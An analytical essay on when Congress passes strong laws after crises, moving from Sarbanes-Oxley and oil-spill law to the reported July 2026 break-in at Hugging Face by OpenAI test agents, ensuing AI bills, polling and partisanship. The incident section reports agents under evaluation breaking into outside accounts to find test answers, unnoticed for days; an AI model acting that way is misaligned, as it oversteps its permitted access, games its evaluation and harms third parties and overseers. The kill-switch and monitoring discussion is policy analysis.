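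The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to write standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish misconduct. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. Chief executives must certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Companies must also report on their internal controls, the checks that prevent fraud and error, and larger companies need an auditor's opinion on those controls.

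Congress extended the law in 2010, after Bernard Madoff's fraud, by bringing the auditors of brokers under the board. It has also narrowed the law by exempting small and newly public companies from the auditor's opinion on controls. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board as part of a budget bill, but the provision did not reach the final law, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms*. The Senate's rules adviser had found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, so abolition would have needed 60 votes.

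The administration could weaken the board without those votes. The SEC removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent and its chair's pay by 52 percent, though the SEC's chairman said the board's mission "remains crucial", according to CFO Dive. In June 2026 the board itself proposed dropping some of its 2024 standards, including outside checks on how the largest audit firms control quality (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The statute has lasted 24 years, but how strictly the government applies it depends on who is in office.

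### The same obstacles in successes and failures

The table compares the three laws with the main failures. "At first" means the obstacle faded before the final vote. Bold type marks an obstacle that was present for at least a time in a case where Congress still passed a strong law. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Intense opposition | Party division | Economic dependence | Disputed blame | Reliance on industry knowledge | No agreed bill |
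|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments, 1962 | **Yes** | **At first** | No | No | **Yes** | **At first** |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | **At first** | No | **Partly** | **Partly** | No | **At first** |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | **At first** | **At first** | No | **Partly** | **Yes** | **At first** |
| Background checks, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Volcker Rule, from 2010 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
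| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 737 MAX, 2020 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Federal privacy law, from 2017 | Yes | Partly | No | At first | Partly | Yes |

Every obstacle was present to some degree before at least one strong law, so none of them always prevents one. Severe economic dependence was present only where no strong law followed, but there is only one such case.

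Party division seems to separate the two groups best. It was absent or had faded by the final vote on all three strong laws, and it persisted in most of the failures. This is partly circular, because legislators who expect a popular bill to pass have good reason to vote for it. On July 17, 2002, House members split 218 to 207, along party lines, over whether to accept parts of the Senate's accounting bill. Eight days later, all but three voted for the final law. The near-unanimous vote was a sign that Republicans had stopped resisting, but WorldCom and the falling market better explain why they stopped. Low party division was also not enough to produce a strong law after the 737 MAX crashes.

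A ready proposal is another plausible condition for a strong law. Kefauver and Levitt had each done most of their work before a disaster made it useful, and the same was true of the work on the oil-spill bills. But Manchin–Toomey was ready too, and so were the main ideas in the Volcker Rule.

A clear corporate culprit probably makes a strong law more likely. Romano points out that the stock-market crash of October 1987, then the largest one-day fall in history, came without a scandal and led to no significant increase in regulation. As a counterexample, she notes that Congress first regulated trading in grain futures in 1921, after farm prices collapsed, although there had been no scandal.

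The industry's position may matter as much as its size. Enron's collapse discredited the accountants just when they needed political support. According to Taylor, the largest oil companies expected to pay for all the damage from a big spill whatever the law said, so mainly smaller operators lobbied for the liability cap. Supporters of each law also conceded something that mattered to opponents. Kefauver lost his price controls, Bush got his liability cap, and Sarbanes dropped a rule on how companies account for stock options. The 2022 gun law passed after a similar concession.

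The 1962 law also offers one way to handle an industry that knows more than its regulator. The company pays for the research and produces the evidence, but a government employee decides whether it is good enough. Kelsey only had to see that thalidomide's makers had not shown it to be safe, which did not require understanding the drug better than they did. The law then put the burden of proof on companies and removed the 60-day limit that had worked in their favor. At the FAA, by contrast, Boeing's employees could both produce the evidence and approve it.

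These cases are far too few to rank the conditions. Six obstacles, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only eight cases, chosen because their outcomes were already known. Several conditions also occurred together in the successes, so nobody can tell from these cases which ones were necessary to produce a law.

### Whether crises produce bad laws

Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Sarbanes–Oxley is a warning against legislating in a crisis. She examines four of its provisions: limits on auditors' consulting, independent audit committees, a ban on company loans to executives, and certification of accounts. Reformers had wanted some of these for years, and she argues that they presented them as a response to Enron's collapse, whether or not the measures would have prevented it. Most research available at the time suggested that consulting did not make audits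 worse. Of 63 witnesses at 17 congressional hearings, only five mentioned any data on the question, and legislators did not follow up. The Senate added the loan ban on the floor without debate.

She also argues that the costs fell hardest on small companies. In one survey, firms with revenue under $25 million expected to spend about $222,000 on outside help with the rules on internal controls, while those with more than $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million. As a share of those revenue thresholds, the small firms' expected spending was about 15 times as high. However, only ten small firms answered, and some of the spending was probably a one-time expense.

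Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the drafting was uneven and that Congress did not vet the Act in the usual way, but argues that it seemed to have improved how companies were run and that evidence on its costs was not yet available. Coates (2025), drawing on later evidence, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* that inflation-adjusted compliance costs began to fall after the audit board simplified its standards in 2007. Companies' corrections of past accounts rose at first, as auditors looked harder, and then fell. In a 2013 government survey, 80 percent of companies said the auditor's opinion had improved their internal controls.

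Coates has advised the audit board and worked at the SEC, and some of his evidence is weak. He notes that more companies went public in 2021 than ever before, but this doesn't show how many would have done so without the Act. His case is strongest for the board and the rules on controls. Romano persuasively criticizes how Congress handled the evidence, but the board is not among the four provisions she attacks, so she and Coates could both be largely right.

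Other crisis laws have drawn similar complaints. *Orphans in the Market* describes the trials that the 1962 amendments required as rigorous but costly. Companies have less reason to pay for such trials when few patients need the drug.

Romano believes the normal bargaining over a bill improves it. That bargaining also favours whoever is best organised, and in 2000 it had protected the accountants from most of what Levitt proposed. Congress also does not always hurry after a disaster. It spent well over a year on the Oil Pollution Act, including a long and open negotiation between the two chambers. The Act's worst provision, the cap on offshore liability, came from lobbying and a veto threat rather than from haste.

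## Congress after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Anyone who compares the earlier cases knows how they ended, and so can easily overrate whichever obstacle came last. By contrast, Congress's response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was still unfinished in early December.

From July 9 to July 13, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to measure their hacking skills, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. The agents were looking for answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they took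 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and broke into four accounts on four online services.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face did not yet know whose AI was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the AI was its own. Forlini cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's announcement.

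The incident is a weak test of how Congress would respond to an AI disaster. It was new and alarming and revealed that worse harm was possible, so it qualifies as a potential focusing event. But the main victim was a company, and no one died, so there were no bereaved families to write to lawmakers, as there were after Parkland. It also happened less than four months before a midterm election. If Congress had quickly passed a strict law after so mild an event, that would have been good evidence that the usual obstacles are weak for AI, but the lack of a law is much weaker evidence that they are strong.

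### Two bills in July

Members of the House introduced two bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

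The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, whose main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would give frontier developers duties that depend on their size, including risk management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents.

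The FRONTIER Act predates the break-in. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft on June 4, five weeks before the break-in. Congress therefore already had a proposal, as it had not after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but members were divided over it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft by June 10.

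### September

Congress responded most intensely seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two days later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models.

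ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were reacting partly to Coxon's warning, though OpenAI had also published new information by then, in a detailed report on the incident. Still, the timing does not fit a simple pattern in which attention peaks at the event and then fades.

President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. He also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June export controls on two Anthropic models supported that argument.

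Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued on September 15 that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on development. A moratorium was the most extreme proposal available. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had announced a bill the week before to pause advanced AI development, but neither of the July bills would impose a pause. Johnson's argument about China was therefore a much weaker objection to audits and incident reports than to a moratorium.

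In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that they had not released its text and that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

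On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged their leaders to act immediately. Their letter called the recent incidents "warning shots" (quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, Representative Lori Trahan's office, 2026). A warning shot is an AI-caused event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people that worse is possible. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

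The Senate talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, so the senators learned the scale of the break-in from Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that China would not slow its AI development if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

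### What the proposals would require

Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was also being revised in December. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes a revision that would give the government much more power than the July version.

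| Proposal | What it would require | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, planned revision | Also access for evaluators inside the largest companies, and reports of near misses | The government, which could order fixes or pause a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Means of shutting a model down, incident reports and preserved records | Secretary of homeland security |
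| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy Department |
| Kennedy's bill | A kill switch | The company that owns the model |
| Sanders's bill | A ban on superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced development until safety rules exist | A federal regulator |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by outsiders, who would need no licence | The government, if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

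A kill switch would probably not have stopped this break-in, because for four days nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that there was anything to shut down. The kill-switch bills are the easiest to explain to voters, but rules on monitoring and outside evaluation would better address the cause. Those rules would have to cover models under test, because at least one of the models involved was an unreleased internal prototype.

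Stan also points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the AI Kill Switch Act. An official might never order a shutdown if they consider the danger a hoax, or might order one too readily if they have a grudge against a company. Audits and reporting duties leave less to one person's judgement, although somebody still has to enforce them.

Liability would depend less on regulators. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that existing negligence and consumer-protection law may cover some AI incidents. He suggested that Congress consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in caused no injuries or deaths. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access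 law, seeking a court order against further intrusions. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### State laws and preemption

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but generally requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers.

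Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws before most of them existed. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then failed to get a ban into a defence bill. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a milder provision that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

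This dispute resembles the one that helped stop the 2022 privacy bill and involves some of the same people. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Roll Call noted that the preemption provision also made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some AI-safety advocates and some Democrats. The three-year limit partly addresses the Californians' old complaint that a federal law could freeze privacy rights for decades, but AI can change a lot in three years.

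How much a state would lose through preemption depends on whether it strengthens its own law. The FRONTIER Act's audits go further than what California and New York now require of developers, so residents of both states might gain protection at first. But Trahan writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to strengthen the RAISE Act. As a state's law improves, its representatives need a stronger federal law before they have reason to accept preemption, so the bargain may become harder the longer Congress waits.

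### The midterms and the committee disputes

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though this does not show which AI laws they wanted.

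Van Hollen then challenged Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, for the post of majority leader, and AI became part of the contest. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both men for an AI plan they could start on their first day. He also proposed a select committee on AI, as Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had in September. Van Hollen answered with a three-part plan, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He would set up a joint committee of both parties, have existing committees investigate the industry, and bring bipartisan AI bills to the Senate, including a requirement for independent evaluation of leading companies.

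A dedicated committee could build up expertise that Congress lacks and coordinate work now split among several committees. It could also become a substitute for passing legislation. In 2024, a bipartisan working group led by Schumer recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer's mistake was to do much of that work in private. Public hearings would make senators' positions easier to see, but the privacy bills had public hearings and still failed.

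By early December, none of the proposals in the table had become law. The bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Which obstacles have appeared

Four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the lack of a new law is so far only a delay. Congress took nearly eight months to pass a law after Enron's bankruptcy, almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. But it passed the 2022 gun law about a month after the Uvalde shooting, and the 1962 drug amendments less than three months after *The Washington Post* made thalidomide famous in America, though Kefauver had spent years preparing them.

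The clearest obstacle was party leaders' control of the agenda. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor under Johnson, who thought companies could regulate themselves. Trump's opposition probably discouraged other Republicans from working on bills he might veto. Members also had not agreed on a bill, and even those who wanted one disagreed about preemption. The election took up much of the fall, but the stalled Cruz–Klobuchar talks suggest that more time alone would not have produced a deal.

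The argument about China resembles Louisiana's fear of losing oil rigs, because in both cases politicians expect a rule to send something valuable elsewhere. Trahan replies that leading AI companies have stayed in California under its new law. That law mostly requires disclosure, so their staying is reassuring about similar laws but is weaker evidence of how they would respond to mandatory approval of new models.

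Other obstacles have not appeared, some because legislation has not advanced far enough. No major safety bill has faced a cloture vote, so the filibuster has not yet stopped one. There is also no statute yet for agencies to dilute or a later government to repeal. OpenAI attributed the break-in to its own models rather than to one careless employee. Lawmakers did depend on the industry for information, as Altman's absence from the hearing showed, but they still wrote several bills.

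### Whether a law is now likelier

Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the midterms made strong AI legislation much more likely. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they need only four Republicans for cloture, and a heavy defeat may have made Republicans more willing to defy Trump. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition, partly to prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029. He predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stricter than the July FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption of state laws and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

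The change in party control removes an obstacle, since Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor. Companies' attitudes also seem to be shifting. Trahan's office lists industry groups among the FRONTIER Act's supporters, and Anthropic wrote its own bill. But companies may want a federal law mainly because it would replace stricter state ones. Four Republican votes can also be hard to get. In 2010 Democrats and their allies held 59 Senate seats and still could not pass an oil-spill bill.

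The larger doubt is whether Trump would sign a strict bill. Hashim thinks the defeat could lead him to replace his advisers and accept something he would once have rejected, but concedes that nothing about Trump is certain. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light-touch regulation. A light-touch bill seems to me more likely than a strict one to become law in 2027, but it could leave out the power to stop a dangerous model.

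If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Hashim thought Democrats could have at most 56 senators and 261 representatives, and even then supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Fifteen Republican senators voted for the 2022 gun law, but they were not defying a president of their own party.

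## Whether AI safety will divide voters and legislators by party

A federal AI safety law would need Republican votes, which will be much harder to win if AI becomes as partisan as gun control. Partisan sorting, in which opinion on an issue comes to follow party membership, is nearly complete on guns. It has begun on AI, but in late 2026 most voters in both parties still wanted more regulation.

### How far apart the parties are

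Gallup regularly asks whether laws on gun sales should be made stricter, made less strict or kept as they are. In October 2026, 56 percent of adults wanted stricter laws (Brenan, 2026, *Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban*). The two parties were 73 points apart. For the first time in Gallup's polling, more Republicans wanted less strict laws (31 percent) than stricter ones (16 percent).

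The gap on AI is much smaller. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October poll of 2,980 Americans on whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports how 1,330 citizens answered a similar question in February and March. Navigator Research published a fourth poll, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

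| Poll, 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October | Laws on gun sales should be stricter | 89% | 16% | 73 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 |
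| Navigator Research, October | There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |

These gaps are approximate. AP-NORC (2026) reports a margin of error of more than four points for each party, so its 22-point gap could plausibly be about 16 to 28 points. The gaps also depend on how the question is worded. Democrats who say the government is doing too little may partly be expressing disapproval of Trump, which could be why the gap is smallest on the one question that mentions neither the government nor the speed of AI.

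Specific AI proposals produce almost no gap between the parties, but so do some specific gun proposals, so the general questions are a better guide to how partisan an issue is. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, in which 72 percent of each party's voters supported mandatory safety tests before release. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of specific gun policy proposals* (2023), 89 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Republicans favoured keeping guns from people with mental illnesses. Support for background checks was also nearly equal across the parties in 2013, and the bill still failed.

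### How the gap has changed since 2023

Pew has repeated some of its questions about AI, though they measure concern and trust more than support for rules. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) provides the figures for concern, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) provides those for trust. Both count independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

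| Opinion | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% | 2025: Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024: Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | 2026: Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024: Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% | 2026: Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% |

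In 2023, Republicans were the more worried party. Since then, on every question, Republicans have grown more relaxed about AI and Democrats more wary.

Confidence in the government would probably have changed regardless of AI developments, because a Republican replaced a Democrat as president between 2024 and 2026. Changes in how much people trusted companies are better evidence of sorting by party. The parties were one point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart in February 2026, although they were judging the same companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar pattern in May, when 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

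The trend may have stalled or reversed after that. Between the Annenberg poll early in the year and the October one, the share who thought the government was doing too little rose by 15 points among Republicans and nine among Democrats. The two polls used different methods, so the narrower gap between the parties may not be real, but Republicans were probably not turning against regulation. Between the polls, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Trump had called the alarm about AI a hoax. By contrast, Republican support for stricter gun laws fell by nine points over the past two years, from the 25 percent Gallup found in 2024.

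### How an issue becomes partisan

In *Issue Evolution* (1989), the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson described how American opinion on race came to follow party. Party leaders take opposed positions first. Activists and donors then move to the party that agrees with them. Ordinary voters follow more slowly, some by changing their minds to match their party and others by changing parties. Eventually a position can become part of being a Republican or a Democrat, and a person who abandons it may seem disloyal to friends and colleagues.

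Congress came to divide by party on guns within about a generation. In 1994, 38 House Republicans voted for a ban on assault weapons and 77 Democrats voted against it. When the House voted on universal background checks in 2019, only eight Republicans voted for them and two Democrats against.

Experiments on other issues show how strongly voters can follow a party's position. In Geoffrey Cohen's "Party over Policy" (2003), students judged a welfare proposal mainly by which party supported it, even when its content contradicted their own views. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, in "Does Party Trump Ideology?" (2019), told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. On average, Republicans moved toward the position attributed to him.

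These experiments did not concern AI, but people have had far less time to form views on AI than on welfare, so a clear message from a party leader might change their views more. In September 2026, many Republicans did not seem to have received such a message. *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 42 percent of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, though none were unsure about his performance as president. And 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80 percent of Democrats.

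### What the parties' leaders have told voters

Republican leaders have given their voters several reasons to oppose AI rules. Trump has talked of a hoax, and Mike Johnson thinks companies can regulate themselves. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters in June that he was against "any form of preventing innovation" (Roll Call). Trump has also resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

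But prominent Republicans publicly disagree with them. Josh Hawley wants companies to pay for the harm their AI systems cause. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed AI rules for his own state and opposed federal preemption. When Roll Call reported on the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, three Republicans and three Democrats had signed on to it.

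Trump's message has also been mixed. In June, Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. A few days later, Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". By September, he had set up voluntary testing of models and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord.

Democrats were divided too. On the day Lori Trahan released the bipartisan draft with Jay Obernolte, a commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu later said the commission spoke only for itself, but the country's largest union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the draft's preemption of state laws.

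The Democrats' quarrel is weak evidence that AI safety won't divide people by party, because they were arguing about how strict a federal law should be and how it should affect state laws. Hawley and Johnson disagree about whether companies need binding rules at all. If AI safety does become partisan, it will probably be because Republicans side with Johnson.

Neither party yet has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. A party has a reason to pick a fight over an issue when it expects to gain from it, so this uncertainty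 may have slowed partisan division over AI.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides of the AI debate gave money to both parties. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its main opponent was Public First, a network that supports AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Each network set up one fund for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

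Candidates in both parties had a reason to take either side on AI safety, but that may not last. The NRA once supported many Democrats and now gives almost entirely to Republicans. If one party's leaders keep blocking AI bills, donors who support AI safety may decide that helping that party's candidates is a waste of money.

Hashim, who expects Congress to pass a strict bill in 2027, judged that industry-backed groups did poorly in the midterms and safety-backed groups did well. He also thought AI decided few races, apart from some local contests and ballot measures. A group's record can be a poor measure of its influence, because donors often choose candidates who would have won anyway, and in a year when Democrats won both chambers, a group could look successful just by backing more of them. But the results give legislators little reason to think that supporting AI rules will end their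 careers, which many Democrats came to believe about supporting gun control.

### Which AI issues divide the parties

The parties agree most about keeping AI under control. Tech.co reports that 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey agreed that companies should not build AI until they can control it. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control and protecting workers.

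Republicans and Democrats disagree more about what to give up for safety. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. Still, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April that more Republicans supported AI rules than opposed them, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

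International agreements may be the hardest part of AI safety to keep bipartisan. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

The effect of AI on jobs could unite the parties or divide them. Both want to protect workers, but among employed people in the Annenberg poll, 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. That gap could turn into a dispute over benefits and retraining, on which the parties already have opposing positions.

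Child protection looks less likely to divide the parties. In 2025, the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, led the effort against the ban, partly because she feared it would leave children unprotected.

Data centres divide voters about as much as AI rules do. In October, 88 percent of Democrats and 69 percent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres. But an unwanted one affects its neighbours whichever party they belong to, so local opposition may stay bipartisan for longer.

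### Whether AI has an intense minority

More voters now care about AI. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of people who put it among the five issues for the president and Congress to focus on rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent by October 2026, when 61 percent named inflation and the cost of living. Putting AI in a top five also shows much less concern than basing a vote on it.

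In the October poll, 66 percent wanted more AI regulation and only 12 percent wanted less. By the reasoning that applied to the background-check bill, a senator who backs AI rules would lose votes only if opponents were at least five and a half times as likely as supporters to vote on AI alone. Support would probably fall during a campaign, as it did for background checks, but no obvious group of voters is as attached to AI models as gun owners are to guns. The most committed opponents of strict rules are companies and investors, who have more in common with the banks that fought the Volcker Rule than with gun owners.

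If a minority of voters feels strongly about AI, it probably wants more restrictions and most likely consists of people who live near planned data centres. In the Annenberg poll, 31 percent of Americans strongly opposed building new data centres in their area. Many of them may care more about electricity bills, water or noise than about losing control of a powerful model. A legislator could satisfy them by blocking a data centre or making its owner pay for new power lines, without voting to require safety tests.

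## Whether the same obstacles would hold after a deadlier AI disaster

Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so Congress's slow response is weak evidence of what it would do after an AI disaster that killed thousands. More deaths would bring more attention and anger. But some obstacles in the earlier cases had little to do with a lack of attention. An industry can matter too much to the economy, people can blame someone other than the industry, and a regulator may know too little to enforce good rules.

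### AI's weight in the economy

Oil mattered far more to Louisiana than to most other states. AI investment matters to the whole country, though economists disagree about how much. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An earlier official estimate put the growth of investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent (Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). The economist Dean Baker attributes almost all of that quarter's investment growth to AI, and thinks rising share prices drove much of the growth in consumer spending (Baker (2026), *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*).

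These figures exaggerate what the country would lose if AI construction slowed. GDP counts only domestic production, so an American company that buys a chip made in Taiwan adds almost nothing to it. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that AI-related imports roughly offset the growth from AI-related investment that quarter. Estimates for other periods vary widely, partly because official statistics have no category for AI. Federal Reserve economists cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) put AI's contribution at 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in early 2026, or about a third. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed 0.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors.

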